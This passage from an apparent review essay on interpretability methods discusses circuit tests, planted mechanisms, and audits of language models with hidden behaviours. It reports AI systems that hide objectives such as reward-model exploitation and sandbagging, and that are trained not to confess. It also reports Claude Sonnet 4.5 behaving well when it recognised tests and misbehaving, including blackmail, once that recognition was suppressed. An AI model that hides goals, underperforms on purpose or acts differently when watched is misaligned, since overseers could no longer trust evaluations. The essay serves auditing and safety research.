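The score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit's discoverers had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. The average also hid large differences between prompts, as it does in this example. On some prompts the real circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full network gave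 the two names nearly equal logits, so the divisor was close to zero.

Some of these choices change the question. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if researchers want the circuit to include the components that make the network predict a name at all, and with averages if they want to know only why it predicts one name rather than another. Both questions are sensible, but they lead to different circuits. Other choices make the test too easy. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

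A score also needs a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the full network should each have about an even chance of outperforming the other. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once someone removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full network's performance.
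- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

Two of the circuits came from networks that researchers had compiled from known programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks. The induction circuit continues repeated text, so after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley". The docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code, and the greater-than circuit predicts that a war which began in 1973 ended in a later year.

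| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | passes | passes | passes |
| Induction | fails | passes | passes |
| Docstring | fails | fails | passes |
| Names | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | fails | fails | fails |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were still more faithful than random ones with 90% as many connections as the whole network, so they did capture something real. The tests refute only the idea that each circuit contains everything the task needs and nothing else. In the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not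 measure how often it would miss one.

### A patch through an unused path

A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space that involves many units, so researchers also patch along directions. This can go wrong in a way that a faithfulness score doesn't reveal. For example, suppose a network has three units, A, B and C. A and C copy the input, B is always 0, and the output is 2B + C.

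| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along the direction A + B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The sum A + B is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second. The patch raises it by 4, and because the direction treats A and B equally, each goes up by 2. The output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the network normally relies on C, which the patch did not touch. The output never depends on A, and B carries no information in normal use. So it would be wrong to conclude that the network stores its input along this direction and reads it from there. Patching A and B separately would have shown this, because neither patch changes the output.

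Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such illusions are possible, and called the route through a unit like B a "dormant parallel pathway". They discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is the right one, and don't conclude that researchers should stop patching along directions.

Wu and others replied in defence of a method that searches for such directions automatically. One of their arguments, as summarized in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), is that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and manipulate what the network does. That is also true of the three-unit network, whose output can be controlled along A + B. But someone who wants to know how the network normally computes its output would get the wrong answer. The dispute is partly about what the explanation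 is for, and researchers who report a successful patch should say whether they claim to control the output or to explain how the network normally computes it.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a logical function of two inputs, x and y, that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) but not both (AND). Another is to check whether only x is 1 or only y is 1.

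| x | y | Output | First route: OR, AND | Second route: only x, only y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both routes give the same output in every row, so no performance test can distinguish them. A patch can, by running the network on (1, 1) but giving the first intermediate unit its value from (1, 0). On the first route, that unit computes OR, which is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays 0. On the second, the unit changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output.

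Real units are harder to interpret than this. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates that fit their activations, for a total of 45,543. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched either one under every intervention. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

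A single unit can help explain the large numbers. Suppose its activation is x + y, which is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "on" and AND if we count only values above 1.5, and both readings fit every activation.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer spare units for each function, but didn't solve the problem. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

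These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as bad in language models. The 45,543 interpretations only had to agree with the activations, but the 159 matches survived interventions, which is a much stricter requirement.

### Asking a more precise question

Some of this variety is harmless. If unit A and unit B can each produce the behavior on its own, then "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true, and the only mistake is to call either one *the* circuit.

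Makou and colleagues found many different circuits for what seems to be one computation. They used an automated method to find circuits for copying a sequence of words in five language models, choosing the words from rare, common and in-between groups. The 75 resulting circuits probably differ because the method arbitrarily kept some redundant connections and dropped others, not because the models treat rare and common words differently. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the method was tested on small networks that used separate components for two different rules, it detected the difference. Makou and colleagues might still have missed differences within a component or between word positions.

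Other disagreements are real. Chughtai and colleagues extended the work on modular addition to other mathematical operations, and a second team later proposed a different mechanism for the same task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite these as two explanations that both looked valid but contradict each other. To decide between them, researchers need an intervention where the two predict different results, like the patch that distinguishes the two routes to exclusive-or.

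Intervening on a network can settle which explanation is right only if the explanations are definite enough to contradict each other. Causal abstraction, a formal theory behind many of these tests, requires a map between the steps of an algorithm and the activations of a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that the theory becomes vacuous if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because the map can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. With flexible maps, researchers found over 80% agreement between algorithm and network under interventions, even when the network's weights were random. Strict maps make it hard to judge explanations that are partly right because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, an algorithm either is a causal abstraction of a network or isn't.

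Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers have to choose a level of precision, and a way of measuring it, that suit their goal. Steering a model may take only a rough explanation, while a safety guarantee needs a much more exact one. On this view, many of the 45,543 interpretations compete only because the question "how does the network compute exclusive-or?" doesn't specify how closely the answer has to match. That is reasonable for readings like OR and AND in the unit that computes x + y, where "the unit adds the inputs" is more exact than either. But asking for more precision doesn't help if two exact explanations make the same predictions for every intervention that anyone can perform. Researchers should then say that the evidence can't decide between them.

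He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn this into a theory of measurement. They ask how much evidence one intervention provides, on average, against the nearest mechanism for which the claim would be false. Call this D*. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, to keep the chance of a false claim below α, a researcher needs on average at least

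log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so she needs at least 30 trials if D* is 0.1 and 300 if it is 0.01. In one of their examples, two small networks have identical outputs, but only one of them contains feedback loops. Outputs alone provide no evidence about which is which, however many trials one runs. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17.

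They also narrowed the question from what the circuit is to how few components can carry the answer. To test a set of attention heads, they copied its activations from a run on another prompt and counted how often the network then gave the other prompt's answer. A claim such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time" can be true even if several sets succeed. For seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, they registered in advance their claims about circuits and the number of interventions they expected to need. They established 220 of the 223 claims, and 89% of these took about as many interventions as predicted.

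This is much closer to an external check than anything Furman described, and it works on models that people use, but the claims are modest. On the name task, He and colleagues found that three heads of GPT-2 small carry the answer, whereas the published circuit has more than two dozen. These results are compatible because copying an answer from another run takes fewer heads than working it out with the rest of the network ablated. The number of heads also depends on the threshold, and at 95%, models that differed only in their random starting weights needed either two or three. A certificate that three heads carry the answer also does not show what any of them computes.

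## Testing interpretations on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody can check an interpretation of those three heads against a known mechanism, because GPT-2 learned its own algorithm. Researchers can instead build a mechanism into a network and check whether their methods find it, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers had designed. The mechanism can be a program compiled into the weights, a circuit that training forces the network to use, or a behaviour that a language model learns to hide. The networks become more realistic in that order, but researchers know less about what is inside them.

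### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. One program calculates, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are "x". It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

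Tracr turns the marking step into a layer that processes each position separately, and the averaging step into an attention head, which can combine positions. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations. This network has 14: twelve for the input, one for the marks and one for the running share.

When a network is compiled from a known program, an investigator still sees only the weights and activations, as she would in any other network. If she wrongly reports that the attention head looks for the most recent x, anyone with the program can catch the error. Researchers can also score a circuit automatically by comparing its components with the ones the compiler used. Of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, only the compiled ones passed every test. The others may have fallen short because trained networks are messier or because people had described their circuits less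 accurately. It is hard to tell which, since the true mechanisms of the trained networks are unknown.

Compiled networks look little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, using training only to learn the compression. The program that counts x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

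Compression was more troublesome for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the compiled network was only about 0.8. The compiled network had stored each number's new position as a category, with one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed network seems to have stored it as a single quantity. Even this small amount of training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not a full validation of it.

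### Networks trained to contain a circuit

InterpBench is an attempt to build transformers with a known mechanism while letting training set the weights. It starts from a known circuit, usually a compiled program, and assigns each step of the circuit to a component of a new transformer. During training, it swaps activations between inputs, making the same swap in the circuit and in the transformer, and penalizes the transformer if the two outputs differ.

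This penalty is not sufficient on its own. Suppose the known circuit computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three units, of which only A has an assigned step, the multiplication by 3. Training might produce A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x, which always add up to the right answer. If we run the network on x = 1 but give A its value from x = 5, the output is 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the known circuit after the same swap. But if we give B its value from x = 5 instead, the output rises from 5 to 9, even though B has no assigned step and should not affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned components and penalize any change in the output.

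They built 86 such networks, each doing one small task, and used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a network's connections by importance. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random connection in the real circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had found them about equally good. Attribution patching, which saves time by estimating the effect of interventions from gradients, did badly. A refined version that uses the gradients at several points did about as well as ACDC.

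The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and ACDC behaves more like it does on ordinary networks when it is run on these than when it is run on compiled ones. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. The small gradients may be why some methods that rely on gradients did badly. If so, the ranking of methods partly reflects how the circuits were trained into the networks.

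It also weakens their argument that the benchmark is a worst-case test, so that any method that fails it will also be unfaithful in large language models. That is plausible if the method fails because it can't handle even a simple circuit, but it does not follow if the cause is unusually small gradients.

### The proposal under Furman's note

In a comment on Furman's note, one of InterpBench's authors raised these networks and asked why the field shouldn't require methods to reveal a known truth. Researchers ordinarily have to think of every way an interpretation could be wrong, but the author argued that with planted mechanisms they only have to make the network realistic enough. The author suggested that InterpBench could have been better executed, but found it plausible that researchers could improve their methods by iterating on something like it.

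Furman agreed that this was a good direction but said it would not be enough on its own. He replied that the approach has enough "subtle strings attached" that researchers can't simply try to raise their InterpBench score as they would an MMLU score, and that they still need ordinary scientific precautions.

The two positions are fairly close, since much of Furman's worry is whether the network is realistic enough. A capabilities benchmark can be flawed too, but engineers could check SWE-bench Verified by reading the code. To check whether a high InterpBench score means a method also finds the right circuit in GPT-2, someone would need to know that circuit already.

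### A leaderboard with one known circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is nevertheless close to the scoreboard that Furman found missing. It has two public leaderboards and a private test set, and it covers four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

The first track is for methods that find circuits. For each circuit C in a network N, it measures

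f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and of the answer to another input, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced by its activation on that other input. If m is 4 for the full network, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. One score averages f over the sizes and rewards circuits that perform well. Another averages the distance between f and 1, so it penalizes a circuit that outperforms the full network as well as one that falls short.

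These scores are causal and can be computed without knowing the right circuit. The right circuit is known for only one network in the track, a small one that Mueller and colleagues trained on the name task with an InterpBench-style method. The table compares some results for that network with the distances from 1 in two ordinary language models on the same task.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, distance (0 is best) | Qwen 2.5, distance (0 is best) |
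|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Intervening on every connection, one at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, with gradients at several points | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The last method does well everywhere, which is encouraging. But intervening on every connection gives the best result in GPT-2 and does worse than random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method did poorly in places because it is slow and they therefore ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, which can mislead when one component compensates for another. Whatever the reason, someone who had only the GPT-2 column would have chosen a method that fails in the one case where the circuit is known.

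The networks in the second track have no known mechanism. The task is to find where a network stores a variable from a hypothesized algorithm, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. To test a proposed location, the benchmark replaces the activations there with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the location is right and the network carries the 1, it should now answer 32. The score is the share of these interventions that give the expected answer.

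Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesized algorithm to train directions in the activations, did best overall. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. For the carried 1 in addition problems, the best layer scored 65% in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2. A low score could mean that the method missed the variable or that the network does addition some other way.

High scores in this track also need careful interpretation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements. But a flexible enough map can seem to find an algorithm even in a random network, so researchers should run the same method on a random network before counting such a gain as progress. Furman's warning about simply raising the number seems right here.

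### Language models with something to hide

To test interpretability on larger language models, researchers usually train in a chosen behaviour without specifying its mechanism, so they do not know which weights produce it. Auditing such a model tests whether interpretability helps someone discover what is wrong with the model, not whether it can recover a circuit.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them what it had learned. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams succeeded by inspecting active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which required access to the model's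 activations as well as its answers. But the teams also used other techniques, and four teams working on one model can't show how much any single technique contributed. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) planted deliberate underperformance on tests in some models. To make sure the hidden ability was there, they gave these models a password and required each one to do at least 10 percentage points better with it on at least one task. They also allowed harmless models into the game, so that an auditor who suspected every model would make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues say that talking to the models was not enough to identify the underperforming ones.

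AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training by one of two methods taught them not to confess. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

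The agent can chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool has another language model write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continues. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model.

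Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training. The agent did worst with honesty steering, which adds a direction to the activations to make the model more truthful. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

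SAEs provided little benefit overall, although they helped with some models. One model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion and asked generic questions about coding. A tool can reveal the right evidence without making the audit more successful.

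The scoring is generous because an agent can make nine false guesses and still succeed. Taylor and colleagues' harmless models are a better check on false discoveries. But such models are hard to make, since a base model may already have odd behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own suite.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Models usually learn behaviours over long training on varied data, but researchers often plant a behaviour with a short burst of training on a single subject. Such training may leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces with a simple method. They ran each model on random, unrelated web text before and after the extra training, averaged the difference in activations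 over the first few tokens, and translated the result into words. For a model trained to have false beliefs about baking cakes, the words included "culinary".

An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well as agents limited to prompting at naming the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to something all the training examples share. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also made the behaviour harder to train into the model.

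Mixing in other data is one reply to the objection, but it doesn't work reliably. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, such as recommending Italian food whenever food came up. They adjusted the training so that, within each family of models, the quirk showed up about equally often. They then tested how easily various tools could find it, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the oracle substantially less accurate twice and more accurate twice, and made little difference in the other four.

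More realistic training made a bigger difference. When Szablewski and colleagues included the quirk in the model's original preference training data instead of adding it afterwards, the oracle usually did worse. It also did much worse on models that had learned the quirk only by imitating another model that had it, identifying it 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. Shuffling the training data changed the results little, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the models have only about a billion weights, and results for an unusual taste for Italian food may not apply to deception.

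This is good evidence that common planting methods can make hidden behaviours too easy to find, but it does not show that planted behaviours are always easier to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that planting can also damage a model. In one published suite, models trained to answer "yes" or "no" by a hidden rule gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor will learn nothing by asking such a model for its reasons, so interpretability tools look better by comparison than they would on an undamaged model.

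Damage to a model may also make interpretability tools less effective. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network directly into words. The quirk showed up more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The training methods differed in other ways too, so the damage may not be the cause. Still, some unrealistic features of a model can make a quirk easier to find while others make it harder.

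Their remedy is to check general knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations as well as the planted behaviour. They prefer training on pairs of better and worse answers to training on examples alone. Afterwards they move the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here W₀ are the original weights, W₁ the weights after planting, and q a number between 0 and 1. At q = 0.7, the model keeps 70% of the change. In tests on models with planted medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, this preserved more of the models' abilities. Keeping only part of the change makes a model more like its base model, which isn't quite the same as making the planted behaviour more like a learned one.

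### Which successes carry over

A method that works on one model with a planted behaviour often doesn't work even on another such model. The tools that helped on AuditBench's easiest models often hurt on harder ones with the same behaviours, and the training methods that hid a quirk best in one model family were not always the best in another. Many of the best results also depended on comparing the model with a version from before the behaviour was planted, and many deployed models have no natural version to compare with.

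Three very different tests provide decent evidence against relying on current SAEs for this kind of work. SAEs were no better than neurons at locating variables in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, gave little help in AuditBench, and produced so little usable signal for Szablewski and colleagues that the team left them out of its main results. The tests have different weaknesses, so one unrealistic planting method is unlikely to explain all three results. SAEs did help, however, in the game that Marks and colleagues ran.

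It is harder to test whether any of these successes carry over to learned mechanisms, because nobody knows the true mechanism to check an interpretation against. Behaviours are easier to check. If an SAE feature leads an auditor to suspect that a model is biased against AI regulation, she can ask the model about particular AI laws and about other kinds of regulation, and compare the answers. She can confirm the bias this way even if nobody planted it and she doesn't know whether she has interpreted the feature correctly.

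## Using practical tasks as the judge of interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants researchers to rely much more on checks of this kind, which depend on what a model does rather than what a feature means. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that reverse-engineering whole networks was no longer its main aim and that it would judge its work by practical tasks.

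### The proposal

A project starts from a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers can't pursue it directly because the models that matter most don't exist yet. Instead, they pick a proxy task on a current model, such as finding a model that already behaves better in tests and suppressing that difference. The task is suitable only if success would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

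The team then recommends trying simple methods first, which it calls "method minimalism". Researchers should prompt the model, read its written reasoning and train a probe before inventing a new method. Complicated methods have more settings to get wrong and cost more to run on large models. The team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques.

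It accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. More controversially, it proposes judging this work, too, by results on tasks rather than by how closely an SAE reconstructs activations.

### What the team learned from SAEs

The team's main evidence is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 designing SAEs that reconstructed activations better with a given number of active features, and now thinks this was a tactical error. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error would be. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial features suggests this doubt was justified.

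The team says it learned far more once it tried to use SAEs for a practical task. It had expected SAEs to make probes more reliable on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental regularities in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each standing for one concept, should be less likely to do so.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how this worked for detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, including harmful requests with jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) and harmless requests that contained alarming text but asked only how many words it had. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

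Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

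Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost only 0.002 on familiar test examples but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had probably discarded something the probe needed.

They caution that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose to an ordinary probe. In hindsight, they are unsure whether their original prediction was sound. They gave SAE research a lower priority because several other groups had also found little benefit and they thought a real step forward should have produced more clear successes by then.

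### A larger comparison, and a misleading one

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. It examined whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe would help a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data. With plenty of training data, she would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and her average score on new data would have been slightly lower than with the ordinary probes alone. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data.

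Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the highest activations on 60 datasets, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

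But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent gain had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text, much as the newer language models once looked better than the LSTM because people had tuned them more thoroughly. According to a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

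### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, using 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of SAE features. One task was to detect a concept in a text, and the other was to make the model write about the concept while following an unrelated instruction.

One of the simplest methods takes the difference between two averages:

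w = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

It detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along w. It steers the model by using w as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it to the activations.

A language model gave each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. The table shows averages over both models. In the detection column, guessing would score 0.5.

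| Method | Detection (1 is best) | Steering (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

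SAEs did worse than the difference of averages at both detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features using labelled examples instead of the features' descriptions, the gap in detection nearly vanished, but steering didn't improve at all.

In two other rows, the results limit what tasks can tell us about explanations. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best methods without looking inside the network, so a high detection score is poor evidence about how the network represents anything. The ordinary probe was among the best at detection but nearly useless for steering, so whether a direction works can depend on whether the task is to detect a concept or to produce it.

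### A partial reversal

The steering result for SAEs also depended on the automatic descriptions. If a description is wrong, a feature can have a strong and consistent effect on what the model writes and still fail the test, because the judge checks the output against the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions were partly responsible for the poor result.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their own posts. They looked for features that were active on posts with a certain tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

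This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues had sampled concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were easier, so the old LoRA score is not quite a fair comparison. But the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the concept score alone, and easier concepts would not fully explain that. At least some of the features were better than the AxBench results suggested.

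A task score, like an ImageNet ranking, measures a whole system. Here the system included the SAE, the description and the rule for choosing a feature. Anyone who judged the SAE alone by the first result would have blamed it for mistakes in the descriptions.

### Where SAEs did help

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found SAEs most useful when they didn't know what to look for. Before their final comparison, they noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this difference, which presumably also made the ordinary probes more reliable, and those probes outperformed the SAEs in the final comparison.

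In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues generalize from such cases and argue that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts. This fits most of the results so far. It also makes sense, because anyone who knows which concept they want can collect examples of it and train a probe, but they can't do this for a concept they haven't thought of.

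Even here, simple methods are sometimes enough. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find sentences wrongly labelled as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. In another dataset, a punctuation feature showed them that AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and human text in a space. They later found that an ordinary probe would have led them to both discoveries. The DeepMind team has a similar reservation about the auditing game in which SAEs helped reveal a hidden objective, because some successful strategies amounted to an elaborate text search.

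### The Sonnet 4.5 case

The team's favourite example of a useful intervention uses a simple steering vector rather than an SAE. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the measured rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this vector.

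The intervention was clearly useful because it gave the testers a strong reason not to trust a score of 0% that had looked like a great success. But the new figure doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The DeepMind team says the vector only partly solved the problem, and it considers current tests of this kind highly contrived.

It also doesn't explain why the model misbehaved. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever 2M − T is above 0, where T is how strongly it recognizes a test and M is the strength of some other influence that encourages misconduct, such as playing a villain. The table shows what happens if the two contrasting prompts differ in both M and T.

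| Activation | T | M | 2M − T | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that looks like a test | 3 | 0 | −3 | no |
| Prompt that looks like ordinary use | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Test prompt minus the whole vector (3, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Test prompt minus only its recognition of a test | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Subtracting the vector removes the model's recognition of the test, but it also adds one unit of M, which the misconduct depends on in this example. A researcher who saw only the first and third rows would conclude that the model behaved well because it recognized the test, but the fourth row shows that it would have behaved well anyway.

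The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts that it explains Sonnet's behaviour. It also asks whether the model recognizes tests in particular or fictional scenarios in general. In Anthropic's experiments, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours that the successful vector increased.

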